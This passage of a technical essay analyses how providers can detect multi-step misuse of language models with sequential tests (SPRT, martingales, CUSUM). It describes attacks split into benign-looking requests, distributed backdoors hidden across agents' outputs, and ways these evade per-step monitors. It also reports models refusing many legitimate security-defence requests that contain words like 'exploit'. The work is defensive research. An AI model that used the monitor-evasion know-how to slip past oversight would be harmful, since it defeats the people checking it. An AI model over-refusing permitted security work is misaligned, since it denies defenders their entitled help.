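| A, A | 50% | 0% |
| B, B | 50% | 0% |
| A, B | 0% | 50% |
| B, A | 0% | 50% |

In both groups, half of the opening requests are A, and so are half of the follow-up requests. Each request on its own therefore has a log-likelihood ratio of zero. A detector that scores requests separately and adds the scores can't distinguish attackers from benign users, however many requests it sees. Looking at pairs of requests identifies the attacker at the second request, because no benign user mixes A and B.

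The example still works without the zeros in the table. If 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of benign users mix the two requests, with A and B still balanced, each request alone still gives no evidence, but a pair gives 1.8 nats on average. About four pairs would provide the 6.9 nats.

The same point follows from the chain rule for the divergence. For two steps $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$D(x_1, x_2) = D(x_1) + D(x_2 \mid x_1),$$

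where the last term is the evidence in the second step for someone who already knows the first. In the A and B example, $D(x_1)$ is zero and the last term carries everything. For the biologist it is the other way round, and most of the evidence is in the opening question. Adding up single-step scores replaces $D(x_2 \mid x_1)$ with $D(x_2)$, which can be too small or too large.

A sequential test can therefore use combined evidence, provided that it scores each step given the earlier ones. But it is hard to know which combinations indicate harmful intent. With 100 kinds of request and seven steps, there are $100^7$, or a hundred trillion, possible sequences, too many for a provider to learn from past traffic how often attackers produce each one. The provider needs a monitor that can infer what the steps would accomplish together.

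*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, describes an employee who asks an AI system to keep a dashboard of customer accounts up to date for the board to read on personal devices. The system plans three subtasks: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them with external access. Each is routine, but together they put customers' personal data on an outside service without the required approval. Of 14 such requests, 10 led to plans that broke company policy, although six families of classifier judged every subtask acceptable. A language model that read the whole plan flagged all 10 and none of eight benign plans.

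The 10 out of 10 result means little, because the researchers counted a plan as a confirmed attack only if that same model had called it unsafe. The employee also makes only one request, which the AI system splits into subtasks. The study is better evidence that harmless subtasks can add up to a violation than that a reader of whole plans will notice the violation.

### Distributed backdoors

Hu and Wang tested this more directly, with attacks on teams of AI agents. In a distributed backdoor, the attacker hides pieces of a malicious program in texts that different agents produce, and the last agent assembles and runs the program. Hu and Wang kept the program fixed and varied how much of it was recognisable in a single piece.

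A statistical monitor that scored one piece at a time reached AUCs between 0.86 and 1.00 when the pieces contained visibly encoded data, but only 0.60 when ordinary-looking sentences carried them. A trained detector from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents, scored 0.82 to 0.84 on crudely split attacks and about 0.50 once each piece looked benign. Its score was still 0.50 after the pieces were joined into one long text. A check on whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object scored 1.00.

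These AgentDojo results have almost the same structure as the A and B example. When $V$ is close to zero for every piece, no detector that scores pieces separately can do much better than guessing, even though the pieces together may separate attackers from benign users perfectly.

But the attacks were still hard to catch when a monitor had all the pieces. In one series, the attack succeeded in all 50 runs without a defence. A monitor that received every piece but did not decode them blocked none of the 50. Asking a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to reconstruct whatever was hidden led to 6 blocks. Only a monitor given the attacker's family of encodings in advance blocked all 50, and Hu and Wang describe it as a diagnostic ceiling, not something a company could deploy. The A and B detector has the same advantage, because its designer knew in advance that mixed pairs were the sign to look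 for.

The study shows that steps can give evidence of harm in combination even when each step alone gives almost none. It doesn't show how common such attacks are, because the researchers designed these to be undetectable from any single piece. Their main experiments used three pieces in a single episode, and the harmful product was always computer code. Even then, an AUC of 0.60 is still some evidence. By the normal-curve conversion, the three pieces would add up to about 0.2 nats, which is far too little to act on.

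A person who splits a question about pathogens into separate requests does not encode them, so a capable reader may find the combination easier to recognise. However, Hu and Wang's monitor for assembled code, which was never trained on attacks, ranked harmful instructions in plain language below benign text more often than above it (AUC 0.41). Hu and Wang leave detecting this kind of harm as an open problem.

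### Identical requests, different intent

A hospital hires a security tester to break into its network and report the weaknesses. The tester asks a model to scan a program for vulnerabilities, write code that exploits one of them, and find out which other machines that code would reach. An attacker targeting the same network sends the same three requests, word for word.

Any detector that works from the requests must give a burglar and a tester the same score if they send the same requests. If attackers send such requests more often than benign users do, evidence of guilt builds up against the tester as fast as it does against the burglar. The detector estimates what share of the people who behave this way are attackers, so intent affects the score only as far as it changes behaviour.

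This limits the total evidence. Suppose that for every attacker there are 1,000 benign accounts, and that five of those belong to testers whose requests follow the same distribution as the attacker's. A long enough stream can establish that an account is one of these six, but it can't raise the odds that the account is the attacker's above 1:5, because every further request is equally probable from a tester and an attacker. Moving the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:5 takes $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$ nats in total, and the evidence per step shrinks to zero as the stream approaches that limit.

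Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably deduce intent from a request alone. They gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their introductions. All three refused one and carried out the other. A stated purpose is therefore poor evidence, since an attacker can write whatever introduction works. Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by its technical content instead, including how often legitimate users make it. They add that the ratio between offensive and defensive use might be more informative than the legitimate frequency alone. If each frequency is measured as a share of that group's requests, this ratio is the likelihood ratio of the step.

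Existing safeguards often react to particular words, which are a cruder signal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2 percent of them. The refusal rate was 30.5 percent for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent for equivalent prompts without them. The difference remained when prompts stated that the work was authorised. A stateful monitor that counted refusals as evidence would therefore accumulate evidence against defenders for using ordinary security terms.

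One way round the problem is to track what the answers so far would enable somebody to do, rather than ask about intent. Another is to look for evidence outside the steps themselves. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a programme that gives security specialists more permissive access after checking their identity, trustworthiness and intended use. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, the company announced in April 2026 that it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

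Such checks change the detector's starting odds but not the evidence in each request. If verification reduced the share of attackers from 1 in 1,000 accounts to 1 in 100,000, a stream would need another 4.6 nats of evidence to reach even odds. The hospital's tester would be much less likely to be falsely accused, but a burglar who had obtained a verified account would also be much harder to detect.

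## Sequential hypothesis testing: is this account an attacker?

A provider that can compute a log-likelihood ratio for every step still needs a rule for when to act. Flagging accounts at the first suspicious request will accuse many innocent customers, but most attacks will be over by the hundredth request. Wald (1945) set out such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Engineers still use it almost unchanged, for example in *DKVE* (2026), a scheme for validating the keys of encrypted messaging apps.

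### The test step by step

The SPRT decides between two hypotheses about an account. Either it is benign and its steps follow the distribution $q$, or it belongs to an attacker and they follow $p$. The detector starts a running sum at zero and adds the log-likelihood ratio of each step as it arrives:

$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The test flags the account once $S_n$ reaches an upper threshold $a$, clears it once $S_n$ falls to a lower threshold $b$, and otherwise continues to the next step.

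The thresholds depend only on the error rates that the provider will accept. If $\alpha$ is the share of benign accounts that the test flags and $\beta$ the share of attackers that it clears, then

$$a \approx \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad b \approx \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Every stream that ends at the upper threshold is at least $e^a$ times as probable from an attacker as from a benign user. Summing over these streams shows that the test flags attackers at least $e^a$ times as often as it flags benign users, so $1-\beta \ge e^a\alpha$. The same argument gives the lower threshold. The formulas are approximate because the sum usually jumps a little past a threshold, which statisticians call overshoot.

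Suppose a provider accepts a false-positive rate of 0.001 per account and a miss probability of 0.1. The upper threshold is then $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$ nats and the lower one about −2.3. An attacker's sum ends near 6.8 nine times in ten and near −2.3 otherwise, which averages out at 5.9 nats. Dividing this average by the evidence per step, as before, gives the expected number of steps, by a rule known as Wald's identity:

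$$E[N \mid \text{attacker}] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\,a + \beta\, b}{D(p\,\|\,q)} \approx \frac{5.9}{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The test needs about 12 steps at 0.50 nats per step, the rate estimated above from the AUC of a Llama Guard trained on the attack. It needs about 92 steps at 0.064 nats per step, the estimate for Llama Guard as released. Both are a little lower than the 14 and 108 steps calculated earlier because this test is allowed to miss one attacker in ten. Clearing a benign user takes only about 2.3 nats, which is about 5 steps at the higher rate and 36 at the lower if the scores follow the same normal curves.

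Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer steps on average for either attackers or benign users. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result "unexpectedly strong" because it means a test can't catch attackers sooner by taking longer over everyone else without raising error rates. A test with a fixed number of steps would need 20 steps at 0.50 nats to match these error rates.

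The theorem assumes that the provider knows $p$ and $q$ exactly and that every step is an independent draw from the same one of the two. Where those conditions hold, a provider that finds 12 steps too slow needs better scores or must accept higher error rates. For instance, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1 percent to about 1.4 percent of accounts would cut the average to seven steps.

### Attacks that end before the test does

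The decomposed test cases that Pramod and colleagues used, from the DecomposedHarm collection, also have a median length of seven steps, with a range of three to thirteen. The deadline for detection can come before the last step, because the harmful goal may already be achievable by then. DecomposedHarm marks the request at which this happens. In DecompBench, only one task has as many as nine subtasks, according to Kothamasu and colleagues.

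Detection takes 12 steps on average, but some attackers are detected sooner, so a shorter attack can still be caught. The table shows the share of attacks that a detector would flag by the last step, assuming independent steps, normally distributed scores and a false-positive rate of 0.001 per account. The SPRT column uses the thresholds from the example. The other two columns show the largest share that any detector using the same scores could flag, which follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the standard result on the best test for a fixed amount of data.

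| Steps in the attack | SPRT, 0.50 nats per step | Best possible, 0.50 nats | Best possible, 0.064 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 7 | 12% | 33% | 1.6% |
| 13 | 51% | 70% | 3.6% |

The SPRT does worse than the best possible test here. This is consistent with Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem, which concerns the average number of steps when the stream can go on indefinitely, whereas these streams stop. A detector that knew the attack would have seven steps could wait for the seventh and use its whole allowance of false positives there. But no provider knows the length in advance, and a flag at the last step comes too late to prevent much.

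So the second premise, that enough evidence accumulates before the harm is done, fails for most attacks of this length unless the scores improve considerably. To decide in an average of seven steps at the original error rates, the test would need 0.84 nats of evidence per step, or an AUC of about 0.82 by the same conversion. The premise can hold for long attacks. At the peak pace of the 2025 espionage campaign, even 92 steps take less than a minute. Researchers' test attacks may also be shorter than real ones, because someone had to write and check each one.

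### Port scans, where the evidence is strong

Network security has the best precedent for the SPRT working against real attackers. Before breaking into a network, an attacker often runs a port scan, trying to connect to many addresses to find out which machines are there and what services they run. Older detectors mostly counted how many addresses a remote computer had contacted. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, 2004) looked instead at whether each connection attempt succeeded.

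A benign visitor usually knows the address it wants, while a scanner has to guess. The researchers assumed that 80 percent of a benign visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20 percent of a scanner's. Each failure therefore adds $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats to the running sum, and each success subtracts the same amount. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 and a detection rate of 0.99, the thresholds are at plus and minus 4.6 nats, so four failures in a row are enough to flag a visitor. On average, the test needs 5.4 attempts to reach a decision about a scanner.

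Jung and colleagues developed the detector on six one-day records of traffic and evaluated it on two more, from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBL) and the International Computer Science Institute. The LBL record covers 15.6 million inbound connections from 190,928 remote computers. The new detector caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing system, Bro, had flagged that day, after 4.0 attempts on average and 6 at most. Bro waited for 20 addresses before it flagged anyone. The researchers also compared the detectors on a wider set of LBL scanners, leaving out traffic that Bro was not set up to examine:

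| Detector | Scanners caught | Flags that were correct | Average addresses tried before the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 96.0% | 96.3% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15.0% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 12.6% | 61.5% | 14.1 |

The 96 percent figure overstates the SPRT's performance. Most of the scanners in this comparison were computers that no other system had identified. The researchers classed them as suspects because at least 80 percent of the machines these computers tried to reach had failed to answer. The detector measures almost the same property, and Jung and colleagues admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The results for the 122 scanners that Bro had found independently are stronger evidence of the detector's speed.

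The detector was fast because real scanners failed even more often than the model assumed. Of the computers already known to be malicious at LBL, 99.5 percent had reached only inactive addresses, partly because the laboratory's firewall blocked the services that most of them wanted. A scanner also can't easily avoid failing, because it scans to learn which addresses are in use. Even under the model's conservative assumptions, an attempt provides 0.83 nats of evidence on average. Some modern network attacks provide far more. In *SweepSketch* (2026), which detects floods of traffic spread over many addresses, an attack packet provides about 2.7 nats, and a related running-sum test can raise an alarm at the second packet.

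In a conversation with a language model, the closest equivalent of a failed connection may be a refusal. GPT-5 left 52 percent of the split BSD questions unanswered, and models in the cyber defence competition described above refused 12 percent of legitimate requests. If those two rates applied to the same model and subject, each request would provide about 0.46 nats of evidence, roughly half as much as a connection attempt. But the comparison is loose, and an attacker can rephrase a question until the model answers, whereas a scanner cannot get a response from an empty address.

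The detector's mistakes have counterparts too. At LBL it wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 benign computers, 29 of which were web crawlers and proxies. The crawlers were scanning the site, but without hostile intent, just as the hospital's security tester looks for ways in. The detector also missed 5 of 32 web worms at LBL because they had contacted too few addresses by the end of the day for the test to reach a decision. The evaluation left out every computer that had tried fewer than four addresses, since the test could not reach a decision on so few.

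### Unknown distributions and dependent steps

Jung and colleagues had to specify two probabilities, and the same pair worked at both sites without any training. A model provider would have to specify how probable every possible request is from a benign user and from an attacker. Both sets of estimates would be somewhat wrong, and errors in one would have different consequences from errors in the other.

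A wrong model of the attacker makes the test slow. If real attackers' steps follow a distribution $r$ instead of $p$, the average step adds

$$D(r\,\|\,q) - D(r\,\|\,p)$$

to the sum. The second term is the price of the error, and it can exceed the first. A port scanner with an outdated list of machines might fail on only half its attempts. Its sum would then rise and fall equally often, and a scanner with a slightly better list would usually be cleared.

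A wrong model of benign users is worse, because the promised false-positive rate no longer holds. Benign behavior changes even on networks. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services now come and go all the time, so innocent visitors' connections can fail too.

Treating dependent steps as independent also causes more false positives. Suppose every question has a follow-up that adds no information, and the detector counts both. Its sum reaches 6.9 nats when the real evidence is only 3.45, so the chance of flagging a benign user rises from at most 0.1 percent to as much as 3 percent. Other kinds of dependence hide attackers. Jung and colleagues give the example of a scanner that alternates exactly between active and inactive machines. Its sum alternately rises and falls and never reaches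 either threshold, although it would be very unusual for a benign visitor to alternate so regularly.

An AI agent's steps usually depend on one another. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each action is routine, and the email is a leak only because of what the agent read earlier. The paper's system tracks accumulated risk and estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps. It detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, while checking each step separately with language models detected 52.6 percent. The violations occurred while agents worked on 40 realistic tasks, so the result supports using earlier steps to score later ones but does not measure how well the system can recognise a malicious user.

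### A guarantee that survives dependence

The SPRT can take dependence into account if it uses the probability of the whole stream instead of multiplying separate probabilities for each step. Let

$$M_n = \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}, \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

One can think of $M_n$ as the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and bets, at each step, that the account belongs to an attacker. If the account is benign, the odds are fair. The next step $x$ occurs with probability $q(x \mid \text{past})$ and multiplies the money by $p(x \mid \text{past})/q(x \mid \text{past})$, so the expected multiplier is

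$$\sum_x q(x \mid \text{past})\,\frac{p(x \mid \text{past})}{q(x \mid \text{past})} = \sum_x p(x \mid \text{past}) = 1.$$

This calculation does not require the steps to be independent. Statisticians call such a process a test martingale. It starts at one, never becomes negative, and on average neither grows nor shrinks while the account is benign.

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality about these processes. If the account is benign, then

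$$P(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha.$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with one pound has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever reaching a thousand pounds. The inequality is useful for monitoring because it holds however long the game lasts. An ordinary significance test assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and, as *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) notes, checking its result repeatedly can increase the false-positive rate. With a test martingale, the provider can check after every request for as long as the account exists, and the chance of ever flagging a benign account is at most $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.001$, a provider with a million benign accounts could still expect up to a thousand false flags.

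The guarantee slows detection only slightly, since the threshold of 1,000 corresponds to 6.9 nats, compared with 6.8 for the SPRT. This kind of threshold is often stricter than necessary, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent may have an actual rate of 3.2 percent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold in some cases where the calculations under the benign hypothesis are feasible.

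Benign users do not share a single distribution $q$, since a nurse, a novelist and a biologist ask for different things. An e-process extends the idea to a whole family of distributions. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026), which applies the method to recognising machine-written text, defines an e-process as a running score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one at any stopping time, under every distribution in the family. Ville's threshold still applies. The term is only about five years old, according to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), although the mathematics is much older.

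*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) constructs a test of this type that needs only an upper limit on the probability of a certain event when there is no attack, whatever has happened before. Suppose a classifier marks each request as suspicious or not, and a benign user's next request never has more than a 2 percent chance of being marked. If the provider designs its test for attackers whose requests are marked 20 percent of the time, each marked request multiplies the score by 10 and each unmarked request multiplies it by about 0.82. Three marked requests in a row bring the score to 1,000 and trigger the alarm. The paper averages the scores for a range of rates, so the provider doesn't have to guess the attacker's rate.

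The guarantee holds at any stopping time, but only if the ceiling holds for every benign user, and this condition is where the method is most likely to fail in practice. A provider might find that its classifier marks 2 percent of all benign requests, but this could be because one user in fifty is a biologist whose requests are always marked. The test would then flag every biologist after three requests, and its false-positive rate would be 2 percent of accounts, twenty times the promised rate.

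In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) considers guarantees that hold at any stopping time a natural fit for language models, because people prompt them repeatedly and use the outputs selectively. Xie also sees a place for conformal methods, which set a threshold from past examples. The classical versions assume that the order of the examples does not matter, which is hard to defend for a stream of interactions because users adapt to earlier answers and models change. Xie therefore points to newer versions built for dependent or shifting data. The multi-turn jailbreak detector in *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) avoids part of this problem by applying the assumption only to whole conversations, so the turns within each one can depend on each other. It calibrates its threshold on past attacks so that it stops a chosen share of new attacks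 before the model shows a harmful answer.

That guarantee limits missed attacks, whereas Ville's inequality limits false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could meet it by halting every conversation immediately. The guarantee also requires new attacks to resemble the ones used for calibration. They suggest that a developer could collect calibration attacks by hiring randomly chosen teams of testers, but a weapons-engineering cell in Yemen is not a random draw from that pool, so its attacks may not resemble the testers'.

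### E-valuator

The most direct application of these ideas to AI agents, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026), tests whether an agent will complete its task correctly. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and an alarm means it will probably fail. The paper mentions early detection of harmful runs only as a possible later use.

The system starts with a verifier, a model that scores each of the agent's actions. Nobody knows the true distributions of those scores, so the researchers use past runs to train a simple classifier for each step. Each classifier uses all the scores so far to estimate the probability that the run will succeed. Dividing the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives an estimate of $M_n$ that accounts for dependence between steps.

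An estimated ratio is no longer an exact test martingale, and Ville's threshold can then fail. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest value that the ratio reached in each, and choose a threshold that only a small share of such runs would ever cross. With a limit of 40 percent on false alarms, the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, were as follows:

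| Method | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier scores with a threshold set from data | 36% | 12% |

The bottom two rows set the threshold the same way, but only one combines the scores into a ratio. Part of the gap between them comes from the cautious threshold in the last row. That method stopped far fewer successful runs than the limit allowed and could presumably have caught more failures with a looser threshold. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator needed 5.5 steps on average with a 30 percent limit, while the alternatives needed at least 6.8.

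False-alarm limits of 30 and 40 percent make sense for saving computing time, where a false alarm means one abandoned run, but they are far too high for accusing customers. The method allows a stricter limit, though the number of examples it needs grows quickly. With the researchers' settings, a limit of 0.1 percent requires at least 10,200 streams known to be benign before the test can flag anybody. A large provider could probably collect those. It would have more trouble collecting the attackers' streams it needs to learn the ratio, because attackers may be one account in a thousand and an existing detector caught most of the known ones.

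### An account that was not always an attacker

All the tests so far treat an account as benign or malicious from its first step. But attackers buy or steal old accounts, and customers sometimes turn to something harmful after months of ordinary use. At 0.50 nats per step, the SPRT in the example clears a typical benign account after about five steps and then stops testing it. The port-scan detector also stopped testing hosts it had cleared, so a scanner that began with four successful connections could then scan without limit.

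Removing the lower threshold keeps the account under observation but lets the sum keep falling while the account is benign. After 100 benign steps, the sum is about −50 nats. If an attack begins then, the sum takes about 114 steps to reach 6.9, instead of 14. The longer an account has been benign, the longer the test takes to detect an attack, unless the test allows for an attack that starts partway through the stream.

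## Change-point detection: when did the behaviour turn harmful?

A plain running sum is slow to detect an attack after a long innocent history, because the harmful steps must first offset the innocent ones. Factories have the same problem when a machine makes good parts for months and then goes out of adjustment. The statistician E. S. Page solved it in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954).

### A total that cannot fall below zero

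Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, changes one thing about the running sum:

$$G_n = \max\left(0,\; G_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p(x_n)}{q(x_n)}\right), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $G_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. An ordinary request lowers $G_n$, but never below zero, so an account cannot build up a negative total that would offset later suspicious requests. The table shows the calculation for eleven invented scores, with an attack that begins at step 7 and a threshold of 4 nats.

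| Step | Log-likelihood ratio | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.3 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 7 | +1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | +1.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 11 | +1.3 | 2.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

At step 11 the two totals differ by 2.0 nats, which is the credit the account had built up by step 6. If the account had made a hundred benign requests first, the credit might have been 50 nats, but the CUSUM would still have raised the alarm on the fifth step of the attack.

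The test amounts to a chain of SPRTs with a lower threshold of zero, in which a new one starts whenever the last one ends with a benign result. The most recent return to zero also gives an estimate of when the behaviour changed. Here the estimate is step 7, so a human reviewer can start reading there. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses the same rule inside a single prompt to find the word at which a machine-generated jailbreak string begins.

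### Run length and delay

A CUSUM has no threshold for declaring an account innocent, so it will eventually flag even an innocent account if the account stays active long enough. The usual measure of its false alarms is therefore the average run length, the expected number of benign steps before a false alarm.

The gambler from the discussion of test martingales shows how the threshold limits false alarms. Suppose a new gambler arrives at every step with one pound and keeps betting that an attack began at that step. While the account is benign the odds are fair, so after $n$ steps the gamblers hold $n$ pounds between them on average. When the CUSUM reaches $h$, the richest of them holds at least $e^h$ pounds, so a false alarm must take at least $e^h$ steps on average. A threshold of $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ nats therefore guarantees an average run length of at least a million steps.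 By the same argument, an account that makes 1,000 benign requests has at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm at this threshold.

Once an attack begins, each step adds the evidence per step on average, so

$$\text{detection delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that no test can do appreciably better than CUSUM when the run length is long. He judged each test by its worst case, in which the attack starts at the time, and after the history, that make detection slowest. George Moustakides showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard at any run length, provided that the steps are independent and the detector knows both distributions. Real requests depend on one another, but Tze Leung Lai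 later extended the theory to dependent data. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work and credits Lai with new optimality criteria and with procedures that need less computation.

At a run length of one million steps, the rule gives a delay of about 28 steps at 0.50 nats per step and 215 at 0.064, the rates estimated earlier for Llama Guard with and without training on the attack. The rule somewhat overestimates the delay, because $e^h$ is only a lower limit on the run length. If the provider lowered the threshold until the actual run length was one million steps, the delays would be about 24 and 157 steps, according to a closer approximation by David Siegmund for normally distributed scores.

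A test that looks only for accounts that were malicious from the start needs about 14 steps at 0.50 nats per step and 108 at 0.064. CUSUM takes longer because it must limit false alarms at every possible starting point. Making false alarms rarer adds fewer steps when the evidence is strong. Raising the run length a hundredfold adds 4.6 nats to the threshold, which means 9 more steps at 0.50 nats per step and 72 more at 0.064.

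However, this delay is too long for a seven-step attack. Seven steps at 0.50 nats yield 3.5 nats, a quarter of what the alarm requires, and if scores are normally distributed, a CUSUM would catch fewer than one such attack in a hundred. It would need about 2 nats per step, or a single-step AUC of roughly 0.92, to raise the alarm by the seventh step on average. CUSUM solves the problem of the old account, but with short attacks the second premise becomes harder to satisfy, because the evidence has to add up before the harm is done.

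A provider might instead run an ordinary test on each week's traffic until it raises an alarm. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tried this on a related problem, in which many accounts together send enough queries to copy a model. The weekly test had a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the weeks had been independent, false alarms would have been about 100 weeks apart, and 15 percent of attack-free runs would have produced one within 16 weeks. A quarter did, which implies a gap of only about 56 weeks. A test martingale kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent. The paper does not report how long the martingale takes to detect one important type of campaign, and calls this the most important number it did not measure. A martingale that starts with an account's first step can also shrink throughout a long innocent past, so it may need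 a restart like Page's.

### Shiryaev's version

Lorden's worst case assumes nothing about when an attack is likely to begin. Albert Shiryaev had already taken the opposite approach in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (1963). Suppose that a benign account turns malicious at each step with a small probability $\rho$. The odds $R_n$ that it has already turned then follow

$$R_n = \frac{R_{n-1} + \rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{p(x_n)}{q(x_n)}.$$

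The numerator adds the chance that the account turned harmful at this step, and the likelihood ratio updates the odds based on what the user did. The alarm sounds when the odds pass a threshold. If $\rho$ is right, this rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability that the alarm comes before any attack.

The odds cannot stay far below $\rho$ for long, much as CUSUM's score cannot fall below zero. With $\rho$ at 1 in 100,000, it takes roughly $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$ nats of evidence to bring the odds to even, or 23 steps at 0.50 nats each. A provider can also vary $\rho$ between accounts. If an account's password, payment card and country have all just changed, the provider might temporarily set $\rho$ to 1 in 1,000, and about 14 steps would be enough.

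It is hard for a provider to estimate $\rho$, because it can count only the attackers it caught. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimated the equivalent number by counting, since human annotators had marked every invented passage. A faithful token was followed by an invented one about 0.4 percent of the time. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes two further approaches. One is for a change that comes only after a long period of normal operation, with the detector restarting after each false alarm. This is close to a provider's situation if reviewers clear most of the accounts the detector flags.

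### Scores that are not likelihood ratios

All these results assume that the detector adds true log-likelihood ratios, which nobody has for requests to a language model. In practice, the detector adds some score $Y$ from a classifier. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* works out what this costs. The score must be negative on average for benign steps and positive for harmful ones. Let $\omega$ be the positive number for which the benign average of $e^{\omega Y}$ equals one. The delay is then approximately

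$$\frac{\ln(\text{average run length})}{\omega\, E_1[Y]},$$

where $E_1[Y]$ is the average score of a harmful step. The denominator is the evidence that the score actually delivers per step. It never exceeds the divergence, and it equals the divergence only if the score is the log-likelihood ratio up to a change of scale and offset. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, because $\omega$ shrinks by the same factor. A provider therefore can't speed up the alarm by making its classifier sound more confident.

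The paper estimated that its 33 signals carried about 3.5 nats per token, of which the learned score captured 0.78. At a run length of 100 tokens, the lowest possible delay was 1.3 tokens, the delay predicted from the score was 5.9, and the observed delay was 11.5. The observed delay was about twice the predicted one because successive scores were strongly correlated, which violated the assumption of independent steps. Adding further informative signals did not help, because the trained score did not pick up the information they carried.

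In a long stream, it matters a great deal that benign scores are negative on average. If they average exactly zero, the total wanders instead of returning to zero, and the run length grows only with the square of the threshold. With a proper likelihood ratio, the run length grows exponentially. For a run length of a million steps, zero-mean scores require a threshold of about 1,000 standard deviations of a single score, compared with about 12 for true log-likelihood ratios at 0.50 nats per step.

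The detector by Alshaalan and Rodrigues measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, compares this with its uncertainty over the provider's fixed instructions, and adds up the differences. For benign prompts, the differences average close to zero. On Llama-2-7B the detector reached an AUC of 0.88, and 79.6 percent of its alarms fell inside the jailbreak string. It did even better when the researchers added half a standard deviation to every score, but this also tends to make the total climb on benign text. Short prompts can hide this problem because they end before the total climbs far, but the same setting would flag every long-lived account.

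### SafeDream

*SafeDream* applies CUSUM to jailbreaks that escalate over several turns. Before the guarded model (Qwen2.5-7B) answers a message, the system reads the model's hidden state, the list of 3,584 numbers with which one of its inner layers represents the conversation so far. It condenses these into 69 numbers, five of which measure the state along directions that earlier researchers had linked to refusal. A small network turns the result into a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and the CUSUM adds

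$$\ln\frac{r_t}{1-r_t} - \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. When the total is close to the threshold, a second component simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight continuations with messages typical of attackers and eight with messages typical of benign users, each three turns long, and raises the alarm early if the two groups diverge enough.

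Three classifiers judged every reply. The compliance point was the first turn at which at least two classifiers called the reply harmful, and the lead was the number of turns between the alarm and that point. The tests used three collections of jailbreak conversations. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation on the same topic, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the topic.

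| Benchmark | Attack conversations | AUC | False positives per conversation | Lead (turns) | Best rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | about 30,000 | 0.908 | 7.9% | 1.11 | 0.38 |
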